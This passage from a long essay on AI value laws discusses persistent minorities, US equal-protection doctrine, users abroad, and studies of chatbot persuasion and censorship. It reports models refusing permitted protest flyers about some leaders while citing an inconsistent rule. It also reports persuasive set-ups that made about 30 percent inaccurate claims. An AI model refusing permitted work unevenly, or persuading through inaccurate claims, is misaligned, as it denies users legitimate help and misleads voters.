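In Przeworski's model, the government may be able to manipulate its chance of winning again. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* quotes him as saying that in a secure democracy, all the losers want is to "try again within the same conditions under which they lost". A law on AI values could change those conditions. If many people learn about politics and religion from chatbots, a law that governs what chatbots tell them will influence how they vote on that law later. School curricula and broadcasting rules can have the same effect, but a chatbot can also respond to each person's doubts as they raise them.

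A law that required chatbots to deny having feelings would be an extreme case. The minority who think AI systems might have feelings would have to persuade people who regularly heard chatbots deny it. The denials would be poor evidence, because developers can train a model to give either answer. But many users wouldn't know that, so the law would help create the public opinion that kept it in force.

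Large experiments confirm that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain of assigned positions on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive set-up moved it by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

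In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. The smaller American effects suggest that people are harder to persuade when they already know the candidates well. Few voters have firm opinions about how an AI tutor should discuss God, so voters might be easier to persuade on that question.

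Neither experiment tested a law. The researchers told the models to persuade, whereas most AI value laws require models to be neutral, avoid a subject or disclose something. Participants rated their views after a short conversation, so the experiments didn't measure how many would have voted differently. Outside an experiment, people also hear from relatives, clergy and chatbots that argue the other side. The religious parents worry most about a child who talks to the same tutor for ten years, and neither experiment included such a child.

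Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, and that tailoring arguments to the individual added little. New York's ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's "personal opinions" would not restrict that method. A rule on accuracy might affect persuasion more, since the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less truthful. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 percent of the models' claims were inaccurate.

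Some AI value laws could therefore protect the losers' chances of winning later. Without rules, a rich developer or a well-funded campaign could use chatbots to spread its view, and a group with 2 percent of the voters would probably have less money to reply. A law that stopped chatbots from pushing either side would help that group reach undecided people. Under Kelsen's condition, the group has a complaint only if the law makes it harder for the losing side than for the winning side to argue its case.

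### Expiry dates, reviews and published dissent

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it, so a divided legislature can let it lapse. Congress's 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset clause, and it ended in 2004 without a repeal because Congress didn't renew it.

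Sunset clauses help groups that are close to winning, but the religious community would lose the renewal vote 11 to 1, just as it lost the original vote. Participants in Kern and colleagues' experiment thought the process less fair after every loss, which suggests that renewal votes might even do harm. Sunset clauses can also remove protections for minorities. Congress had to renew a central part of the Voting Rights Act four times, and an exemption for religious AI tutors that expired every five years would leave the parents just as dependent on the majority's goodwill.

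An expiry date is more useful if people know by then what the law has done, so a legislature could require a review of whether it had changed how people were persuaded. Reviewers might randomly assign 10,000 adults to discuss a disputed question with a model that followed the law or with an otherwise identical one that didn't. If individual opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 points between the groups' average opinions. It would miss effects that took years to develop, so reviewers would also need to follow some users over time. The review should come early, before the law has had much time to influence the voters who will decide whether to renew it.

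The review should also have consequences. If the reviewers found that the law had made it harder for people to hear the losing side's case, the law could require the legislature to amend it or let it lapse. Without such a requirement, the majority could acknowledge the finding and leave the law unchanged.

A simpler option is to publish the losers' objections, as courts already do. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial segregation on trains. His opinion preserved the argument for later lawyers, but Black Americans lived under the majority's decision for 58 years before the Court rejected segregation in public schools in 1954. Legislators who opposed an AI value law could likewise attach a statement explaining what they thought it would do and what evidence would prove them wrong, so that a later review could test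 their predictions.

Few voters would read such a statement, but chatbots could make it easier to find. The law could guarantee that a model may explain the dissent accurately and help users write the best case for repeal, even if it must otherwise follow the majority's rule. A chatbot required to deny having feelings could still explain why some people think the requirement is wrong. This would protect the minority's chance to become the majority, which Kelsen's condition requires. It would do less for the religious parents, because they object to what a tutor teaches a six-year-old who doesn't know the law exists, and the guarantee covers what a model tells people who ask about the law.

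## Does the legal test for vulnerable minorities find the groups most exposed to AI value laws?

A sunset clause or a published dissent leaves the decision with the majority, but a court can overturn that decision. American judges have an old theory about which minorities most need courts to do so. It began as a footnote in United States v. Carolene Products (1938), a case about milk regulation.

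### Footnote four

In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", which is skimmed milk with coconut oil or another fat added in place of cream. A company accused of shipping it argued that the ban was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that judges should presume that legislators had a rational basis for an ordinary commercial law.

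In his fourth footnote, Stone suggested three kinds of case in which judges might presume less. The first is when a law seems to break a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as the ban on abridging free speech. The second is when a law restricts the political processes people normally use to get bad laws repealed, including voting, spreading information and holding meetings. Finally, he raised the possibility that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" keeps those processes from protecting them, which might call for "more searching judicial inquiry".

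Stone wrote that the Court did not need to settle any of this yet, and he spoke for only four of the nine justices, including himself. Of the other five, two took no part in the case, one dissented and one agreed only with the result. The fifth, Hugo Black, did not join the part containing the footnote, as Strauss notes in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?*.

Stone's examples of laws against religious and national minorities all concerned schools. The Court had struck down an Oregon law requiring nearly all children to attend public schools, bans in Nebraska and Iowa on teaching young children in foreign languages, and Hawaii's restrictions on Japanese-language schools. A law on what AI tutors may teach and in which language would raise much the same issues.

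The legal scholar John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a general theory in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*. Ely thought judges had no special insight into which values are right but could act as referees because they don't have to win elections. He argued that they should keep the channels of political change open and step in when prejudice stops elected officials from representing a minority. In Ely's account of prejudice, as *Beyond Carolene Products* (Ackerman 1985) describes it, legislators divide people into "we" and "they", then overestimate how dangerous "they" are and underestimate how much the two groups have in common.

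On Ely's theory, a judge who overturns a law is correcting a faulty process, and can claim to reach the result a fair legislature would have reached. That makes judicial review easier to reconcile with democracy, but it also means the judge must find prejudice before stepping in. The legislators in the AI tutor example like the strict religious community and outvote it anyway, so the theory would give a judge no grounds to overturn their law. Christiano thinks permanent defeat weakens the duty to obey the law even without prejudice.

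In *Dissent, Diversity, and Democracy*, Charles brings the two ideas closer together. He cites footnote four for his definition of a minority and argues that perpetual losers don't govern themselves, even if they have fair procedures and a few guaranteed rights. A court can enforce those guarantees, but it can't easily give a group a share in making future laws.

### Are groups that stand out really weaker?

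Ackerman accepted that courts should protect people whom the law keeps from voting or organising. But he argued that for minorities that take part in politics freely, being discrete and insular is usually an advantage, so the test may protect the wrong groups.

A group is discrete if outsiders can easily identify its members. It is insular if its members deal mostly with one another at work, school and worship. Ackerman considered Black Americans both discrete and insular. Women are discrete but scattered through society, gay people are largely anonymous but somewhat insular, and poor people are both anonymous and scattered.

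Any group that wants to lobby has to overcome free riding. Members gain from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Insular groups handle this better because their members see giving to the cause as part of who they are, and neighbours notice who doesn't give. Organising is also easier for them, because they can spread a message through existing congregations or businesses and choose leaders whom people already trust. The strict religious community has all these advantages, whereas people who think AI systems might have feelings may not know anyone else who agrees with them.

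Where a group lives can also add to its political influence. By Ackerman's estimate, an insular group with 12 percent of the population could be a majority or a decisive bloc in 20 to 30 congressional districts. If the group were instead spread evenly across the country, and its leaders could influence only 10 to 20 percent of its members, any member of Congress who ignored the group would still risk losing 1 or 2 percent of the vote.

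To analyze discreteness, Ackerman borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that people complain less when they can leave. Unlike a Black man, who couldn't conceal his race, a gay man in 1985 could escape much prejudice by concealing his sexuality. A gay rights movement therefore first had to persuade its members to identify themselves, which exposed each of them to that prejudice.

Ackerman thought prejudice could cancel these advantages only if it was extreme. He imagined a member of Congress who is 20 votes short on a bill that matters greatly to her district. A minority bloc has 25 votes, but she lets the bill fail because her voters would rather lose it than see her ask that bloc for help. Ackerman doubted that many districts were still like this.

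He also pointed out that fair bargaining does little for a very small group. A judge estimating what an unprejudiced legislature would have done should expect a group with 12 percent of the population to win far more often than Jehovah's Witnesses, whom he put at half a percent. For a group with a hundredth of a percent, removing all prejudice would change almost nothing, so footnote four helps the smallest persistent minorities least.

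Roy (2002), in *Carolene Products*, gives a reason to take discreteness more seriously. In his model, three players repeatedly divide a dollar by majority vote. Suppose players 1 and 2 take 50 cents each, and player 3 offers player 1 two-thirds of the dollar to switch sides. If player 1 accepts, she gets 67 cents once, but alliances may then keep shifting, which would give her about 33 cents a round on average. If she values each round 80 percent as much as the one before, switching is worth $2.00 in total and staying is worth $2.50, so she stays and player 3 gets nothing for as long as the game lasts.

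In Roy's model, a majority can have good reason to hold together, whereas Miller expected majorities to be insecure, which would give losers hope. The majority needs a way to decide who belongs, and a trait that is visible, hard to change and already socially important makes this easy. The qualities that help a minority organise may therefore also help everyone else combine against it.

The voting evidence gives some support to both Roy's model and Ackerman's account. In Hajnal's studies, Black Americans, the standard example of a discrete and insular group, were on the losing side far more often than others in candidate elections, but hardly more often in votes on California's ballot propositions. Roy's model fits contests in which the majority can gain by staying together, while Ackerman's account fits ordinary questions on which the majority splits.

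### Losing the vote and losing a right

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished the people who lose a vote, the decisional minority, from the people whose rights are at stake in it, the topical minority. He thought majority tyranny was most worrying when these were the same people. Both sides of this debate tend to blur the distinction.

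With AI value laws, the minority that loses the vote often differs from the minority that loses a right. People who think AI systems might have feelings would lose a vote on requiring chatbots to deny it, but the law wouldn't take away any of their rights unless it also limited what they could say or hear. A disabled teenager whose chatbot becomes less useful under New York's law is in the opposite position. She couldn't vote, and her parents may have supported the bill. An audit of win rates would identify the first group but miss her. The religious parents consider themselves part of both minorities, but the majority would deny that they have a right to a believing tutor.

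Waldron used the distinction to argue that courts should not have the last word on rights. He assumed a society with working elections and courts, in which most people take rights seriously but disagree about what they are. Judges disagree too and decide by voting, so citizens can ask why the votes of nine people should count for more than theirs. Waldron also doubted that judges reason better about rights than legislators, because judges spend so much effort on precedents and the wording of old texts. He pointed out that the British Parliament debated the morality of abortion at length in the 1960s, while the US Supreme Court wrote little about it in *Roe v. Wade*.

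Waldron made an exception for some minorities. He described discrete and insular minorities as existing "apart from political decision-making" (quoted in Hobbs 2017, *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*). He thought that if most people were too prejudiced to care about such a group's rights, his assumptions would fail and the case for judges would be stronger.

His argument is less convincing for details that legislators never discuss. New York's legislators may not have noticed that they were ruling out believing tutors, so there may be no careful debate for a judge to override. A single person can also get an answer from a court. In 2021 an eleven-year-old transgender girl, known in court papers as B.P.J., sued West Virginia over a law that kept her off the girls' running teams. She was the only transgender girl publicly known to have sought a place on a girls' team there. One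 person has no weight in a legislature, but the highest court in the country gave her a reasoned reply, although it ruled against her.

### Who gets closer scrutiny now

American judges apply three levels of scrutiny to equal protection claims. If a law classifies people by race or national origin, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. State laws that classify people by citizenship usually face a similar test. A law that classifies people by sex must be substantially related to an important objective. Nearly all other laws need only a rational link to a legitimate aim, including, according to the Congressional Research Service, laws that classify people by disability or income.

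The strictest test protects every race, including the largest. A law that required lending software to favour Black applicants would face the same scrutiny as one that required it to reject them. Stone focused on groups too weak to protect themselves, but judges now mostly consider which trait a law uses to sort people.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three in *United States v. Skrmetti* to uphold Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for transgender minors. The majority held that the ban classified patients by age and medical use, not by sex or transgender status, so it needed only a rational basis. The majority also repeated the Court's usual reason for leaving most laws alone, a presumption that "even improvident decisions will eventually be rectified by the democratic processes", but that presumption is false for a persistent minority.

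Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Clarence Thomas, went further and argued that courts need not apply closer scrutiny to laws that single out transgender people. She used a test, derived by the Court from footnote four, that considers whether a group's members share obvious, unchangeable or distinguishing characteristics that make them a discrete group, whether they have suffered discrimination in the past, and whether they are a minority or politically powerless. Barrett thought transgender people were too varied to be a discrete group, and noted that some later identify with their birth sex again. She pointed out that the Court had refused this protection to elderly, poor and intellectually disabled people, and that as far as she could tell it had never accepted a new group under this test.

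She would make the test harder still. In future cases she would require a history of discrimination in law, and she read Stone's footnote as equating political powerlessness with having no vote. Judges could apply her version more consistently than one that has them guess which groups have political influence. But a persistent minority is by definition a group that votes and loses, so hardly any such group could pass her test by showing that it keeps losing.

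B.P.J.'s case reached the Court together with a similar one from Idaho. Twenty-seven states had passed laws like West Virginia's. On 30 June 2026, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, the justices rejected her equal protection claim 6–3. The majority treated West Virginia's law as a classification by sex and found it closely enough related to safety and fair competition. They left open how strictly judges should review a law that openly classifies people as transgender, though three of the six had already said a rational basis should suffice.

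B.P.J. argued that the state's reasons didn't apply to transgender girls who had never gone through male puberty. The majority answered that if a sex classification is justified in general, the state doesn't have to make exceptions for individuals or small subgroups. Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) calls part of this answer a logical error. The majority had assumed, for argument's sake, that the laws discriminate against transgender people. According to the post, judges who assume this have to ask whether the state's reasons hold for transgender athletes, not just for the much larger class of all males. The dispute matters for any small group because a rule that fits a population well on average can still fit one percent of it badly.

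### Would equal protection apply to an AI value law at all?

Equal protection limits governments. As Barrett noted, the Fourteenth Amendment does not reach private conduct, so nobody could use it against a developer that chose its model's values by itself. Stone observed in his opinion that the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, has no equal protection clause, but the Court has read a similar guarantee into it since 1954. A federal order or a state statute on AI values is therefore open to challenge. If a vendor drops a disputed answer to keep a government contract, the challenger would also have to show that the government was responsible for the change.

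A bigger obstacle is that most AI value laws classify answers, and the answers are the same for everyone. New York's law distinguishes users only by age, and age classifications need only a rational basis. The federal order on "woke AI" classifies ideas as neutral or ideological and doesn't classify people.

A law that treats everyone alike on paper may hurt one group much more than others. In 1979 the Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It held that women challenging the preference had to prove that legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. The religious parents could hardly prove anything similar about New York's chatbot law if legislators never thought of them. Christiano worries about this kind of ignorance, which is close to a complete defence under the 1979 rule.

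The parents would do better to rely on the Constitution's protection of religion, which falls under Stone's point about specific prohibitions. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with parents in Maryland who wanted their children excused from public school lessons with storybooks about gay and transgender characters. By the same reasoning, parents might win a right to withdraw a child from a public school's AI tutor. That right would not give them a tutor that teaches as a believer, and parents with a purely political objection couldn't use the ruling.

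### Four groups and the laws that affect them

The table compares how well four groups meet the footnote's criteria with how AI value laws might affect them. The entries are rough judgements about the United States, and people within each group differ.

| | Transgender people | Speakers of small languages | Disabled people | Holders of rare political views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete? | Some are | Usually, once they speak | Some are | No |
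| Insular? | Partly | Often | Mostly not | Seldom |
| Disliked? | By many people | Sometimes, as immigrants | More often overlooked | Depends on the view |
| Able to bargain? | Mainly through allies in one party | Only where they live close together | Yes, on broad issues | Hardly |
| Named in an AI value law? | The federal order lists "transgenderism" as part of DEI | No | No | Not by name, but the order covers "ideological judgments" |
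| Likely effect | Federal chatbots avoid or dispute their view of themselves | Operators withdraw services they can't check | Loss of useful features | Models stop voicing or defending the view |
| Closer scrutiny under equal protection? | Undecided | Only if the law is really aimed at national origin | No | No |

Transgender people have the clearest complaint about wording. A vendor that wants federal contracts has to decide whether a model may say that a transgender woman is a woman, and the order's list gives it a reason to be cautious. Suppose a transgender veteran asks a federal benefits chatbot about her medical records and it avoids the words she uses for herself. If she sued, government lawyers would reply that the chatbot answers everyone the same way. Following *Skrmetti*, judges would probably require only a rational basis. She could still win by proving that only hostility explains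 the order, since even Barrett accepts that such a law is unconstitutional. That would be hard to prove because the order also covers race and is supposed to make models neutral.

For speakers of small languages, the danger comes from the cost of compliance. An operator trying to avoid New York's fines can test its chatbot's English answers to children for flattery and opinions, but it may have nobody who can check answers in Mixtec, an Indigenous Mexican language that some New York families speak. The cheapest way to comply might be to block Mixtec for minors. Mixtec speakers come close to Stone's description because they are discrete and often insular, much like the German speakers in his Nebraska example. But Nebraska deliberately banned foreign languages, whereas in New York a private operator would remove Mixtec without legislators having banned it.

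Disabled people show why a group's overall political strength can be a misleading guide to its exposure to AI value laws. In 1985, the Supreme Court decided that intellectually disabled people were not politically powerless, relying partly on earlier legislative successes. In 1990, a large disability lobby with support in both parties helped win a national law against disability discrimination. Yet even such a lobby may never hear of one clause in a chatbot bill. If New York's twelve-hour limit on a chatbot's use of what a child confides covers disabilities, a boy who stammers might have to explain every day why he needs more time to answer. The ban on flattery could also limit encouragement for a child who needs a lot of it to practise speaking.

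Disabled people won the 1985 case, which gives them some hope. A Texas city had required a special permit for a group home, and the justices found that the requirement rested on irrational prejudice. But New York could easily give a rational reason for its clause, since a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets can also make the child depend on it. An exemption for features that help with a disability would do more for the boy than a lawsuit, and it wouldn't require proof that the legislature was prejudiced against him.

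People with rare political views do worst under the test for discrete and insular minorities. They are the anonymous and scattered people Ackerman thought it failed to protect, and many are too few to gain much even from fair bargaining. Stone's point about repeal is most useful for them. Suppose a state made chatbots deny having feelings and forbade them to explain the opposing arguments. A judge who followed that part of the footnote would ask whether the law restricted information that people need in order to get it repealed. She could answer without deciding whether the objectors were discrete, insular or disliked, and an experiment comparing users of restricted and unrestricted models could help her. Ackerman did not object to this test, though he rejected the one for discrete and insular minorities.

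## What is owed to users abroad who cannot vote on the law?

Foreigners living abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution, so American courts can do little for them. Suppose a woman in Brisbane asks an AI for a flyer that criticises the king of Thailand, to use at a protest near her home. Suppose also that a girl in Nairobi learns history from an AI tutor that her school built on a free Chinese model. Neither can vote in Washington, Bangkok or Beijing, but rules made there may influence the answers they get.

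This can happen because a developer sells the same model everywhere, because a downloaded model keeps its training when people build it into other products, or because governments have put large amounts of text online that models learn from. A remedy for one of these causes may not address the others.

### One model for every market

A developer can limit a filter to one country, but training a separate model for each country would cost far more. A vendor that retrains its model to satisfy the US order on "woke AI" might therefore sell the same model in Australia and Kenya, where people would get answers shaped by an American argument about race and sex. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that could have similar effects. It concerns companies that train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers,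 according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026).

Developers disclose little about how often one country's law leads them to change a model worldwide. The closest evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. It describes a test of ten commercial models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, researchers sent each model seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places: five that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

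| Request | Refusals, places that permit criticism | Refusals, places that punish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or joke about it | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals cited a rule against criticising any political leader, even though it had written the flyers against Trump and King Charles.

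The averages combine models with very different refusal rates. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer or limerick, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the permissive places and 30 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, although people there can criticise their government freely, so speech laws can't be the whole explanation.

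The Board could not identify the cause. Models might have picked up the pattern from their training data or later training, or companies might have restricted them deliberately. Models might also have refused for the user's safety. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was in Bangkok, where handing out such a flyer can lead to prison. When models advised against joining protests in the restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for the permissive countries.

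The Board argues that protesters in Brisbane might get less help with a demonstration about China or Saudi Arabia. That is plausible but untested, because no request in the study mentioned a protest in Australia. The limericks are better evidence because writing one in Brisbane endangers nobody, though models refused them less often than flyers. Repeating the flyer requests with "I live in Brisbane" added would show how much of the gap comes from concern for the user.

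### Downloaded models keep their training

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't affect those copies, but a restriction trained into the weights does.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. They varied only whether each political request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them criticise, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censorship of social media likewise tolerates much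 criticism but suppresses posts that could lead people to gather.

The China gap also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that developers trained at least some of the restriction into the weights. But Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of weights from those of filters, or show that Chinese law caused either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and in other models trained on R1's answers. The school in Nairobi could be using one of those models without knowing it.

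Chinese models don't all behave this way. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models, and found that some of the Chinese ones criticised Beijing. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and referred to documentation by the United Nations and others. People with the right skills can also change a downloaded model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that in October Interpretic AI released a version of Alibaba's Qwen with the censorship removed, though nobody outside the company had replicated its measurements by the start of November.

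Americans are among the foreigners who use these models. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, people have downloaded Qwen more than three billion times. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without ever disclosing its origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

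These figures show how widely companies use the models, but they don't measure how often customers encounter Chinese political restrictions. A customer asking Airbnb about a late check-in, for example, probably never will encounter them. The committees' Republican chairmen also wanted to promote American alternatives, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Still, their complaint is much like one that users in Nairobi could make about American models. Both complaints are about depending on systems whose makers answer to a foreign government.

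### Learning from state media

A government can also influence models without regulating them. If it controls the press, models that learn a language from the internet will be trained on a lot of what the government wanted people to read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces this process in six linked studies, five of them about China.

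They first compared a public collection of training text with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. In the collection, 1.64 percent of Chinese documents shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from such articles, so their developers had probably trained them on the same material.

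Next, the researchers trained a small open-weight model further on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers to questions in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The effect also spread to Japanese and to the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Text that officials wrote for readers on the mainland could therefore affect users in Japan and Taiwan.

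The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in two languages. Nine assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese politics without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that people don't generally consider it one, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

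Finally, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Models asked in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and the researchers don't know exactly what text commercial developers use. They argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all six results together. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the findings held when they repeated the analyses on newer models, and that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models.

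If the woman in Brisbane has a neighbour who reads mainly Chinese, the neighbour may therefore get a more favourable account of the Chinese government from the same chatbot. The study applies less to the girl in Nairobi, because much of her schooling is in English and Swahili speakers live in several countries, so no single government controls most of what they read.

A law that controls newspapers isn't an AI value law, because legislators didn't pass it to settle how an AI system should answer. If a state has made no decision about AI, foreign users can complain that it distorted what they and others can learn, and that developers passed on the distortion, but not that it excluded them from such a decision.

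### Who should have had a vote?

Democratic theorists have trouble explaining who should vote, because a people can't vote on its own membership until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin answered with the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it.

Goodin wrote "might" because nobody knows before a vote whom it will affect. Whether a New York bill changes anything for the girl in Nairobi depends on what the legislature passes and whether developers then change the model for everyone. Goodin accepted that the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He saw limiting what states may do to outsiders as a fallback.

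Both users have a claim under this principle. Other philosophers would give people more say the more they have at stake, which would favour the girl who studies with the tutor every day over the woman who wants one flyer. But a vote might not help either of them much. Kenyans make up less than 1 percent of the world's population, so they could lose every worldwide vote on how tutors should teach history and become a persistent minority that nobody had counted.

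The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a state commands or coerces, not to everyone it affects. Abizadeh, who argued that persistent minorities have less voting power, applied a version of it to immigration in a 2008 article. In his view, a state that keeps people out with guards and the threat of force coerces foreigners as well as citizens. He concluded that it must justify its border controls to both, through institutions in which both can take part.

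AI value laws rarely coerce foreigners in this way. New York can fine developers, but only over users who are physically in the state. No official will stop the girl in Nairobi from reading another account of history, so on this principle she has no claim to a vote in New York. The woman in Brisbane does have a claim against Thailand, because its criminal law against insulting the king applies to her whether or not a chatbot will write her flyer. That law covers insults made abroad, and in 2011 a Thai court jailed an American over translations he had posted while living in Colorado. The woman could face arrest if she ever visited Thailand.

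David Miller, a British political philosopher, defends democracy within bounded peoples. He replied to Abizadeh that closing a border usually prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them other options, whereas coercion forces them to do something in particular. He also argued that democracy works best in a stable group whose members trust one another, because they are more willing to listen, compromise and accept a loss now, expecting others to do the same later. Millions of strangers who use the same chatbot do not form a group of this kind.

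On Miller's view, the woman in Brisbane should look to the Australian parliament, which can regulate the models that companies sell in Australia. The Kenyan parliament has the same right, but a developer may care much less about losing its customers in Kenya than Kenyan schools care about losing their tutor. The argument that each people should govern itself offers less reassurance to one that can't in practice make a developer change its model. The same argument also gives New York's legislators a reason to avoid deciding by accident what Kenyan schools teach.

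### Christiano on people outside the state

Christiano's theory starts from a group of people who already live under common institutions. When the philosopher Cindy Holder asked him what follows for everyone else, he replied that democracy is especially fitting in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's basic interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. Its members have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, which is a good reason to give them equal votes. Shared courts, schools and laws create common worlds, even without a shared culture. He hopes this describes 80 or 90 percent of the population in many countries.

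The girl in Nairobi doesn't share a common world with New Yorkers. A chatbot law may affect her tutor, but New York's taxes, police and hospitals hardly affect her. An equal vote would give her as much control as a New Yorker has over a society in which she has a much smaller stake. If AI systems came to provide most of people's schooling, medical advice and news in many countries, users of the same few models would have more in common than they do now, but they still wouldn't share courts or taxes.

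Holder suggested that people in separate common worlds have no moral reason to include one another in their decisions. Christiano strongly disagrees, because their interests still overlap to some extent. He thinks Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States, and that for now they should get it through negotiation between governments, provided the governments really represent their people and neither side takes unfair advantage of the other.

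Christiano thinks outsiders should respect the decisions of a reasonably democratic society, because those decisions reflect the interests of its members, who matter as much as the outsiders do. He doesn't explain what respect requires here, but it must be less than obedience. A software company in Nairobi probably shouldn't help children in New York evade the state's age checks, but it has no duty to impose New York's rules about flattery on Kenyan children. This argument also doesn't require the company to respect Chinese content rules, since Chinese citizens never had a fair vote on them.

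Negotiation could work fairly well between Australia and the United States, which are both democracies with close ties, but it is less promising for Kenya. If Washington threatened to cut off Kenya's access to American models unless Kenya dropped an objection, that would look like taking unfair advantage. Christiano thinks that doing this blatantly is publicly treating people as inferiors. Kenya might do better by bargaining together with other African countries.

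Governments also negotiate for their majorities, or for whoever has influence over the government. Australian diplomats may care more about trade with Thailand than about one protester's flyer. If the girl in Nairobi belongs to a religious minority that Kenya's own government ignores, nobody speaks for her in talks with Washington either. Christiano calls his ideas about fair negotiation "pretty speculative".

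### Outvoted or uncounted?

A persistent minority takes part in votes and keeps losing them. Users abroad also never get their way in foreign legislatures, but they have no win rate because they cannot vote there. They may not be a minority either, since a model could have most of its users outside its home country.

Persistent minorities and users abroad have different complaints. On Christiano's account, permanent defeat removes a reason to obey that a citizen would otherwise have. The girl in Nairobi never had a duty to obey New York's legislature, so she cannot lose one. Her complaint is about the law's legitimacy, and it would be just as strong if she had agreed with every earlier New York law and objected only to this one.

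Leaving her out of the vote also doesn't insult her as it would a New Yorker, because she doesn't belong to New York's society and so isn't being treated as an inferior member of it. But two of the interests behind Christiano's theory are still at stake. New York's legislators know even less about Kenyan classrooms than about their own state's strict religious families, so their mistakes are likely to be worse. A child who learns every day from a tutor made for another country may also feel less at home in her own.

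Most remedies for persistent minorities wouldn't help users abroad who can't vote on the law. Voting rules that give extra weight to past losers don't help people who never voted, and auditors can't calculate a win rate for them. Researchers could instead ask people in many countries how a model should answer contested questions, then compare their preferences with its answers. If, on question after question, the answers matched what most Americans wanted but differed from what most Kenyans wanted, Kenyans would have evidence of a lasting pattern, even though nobody had ever outvoted them.

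### Can users just choose another product?

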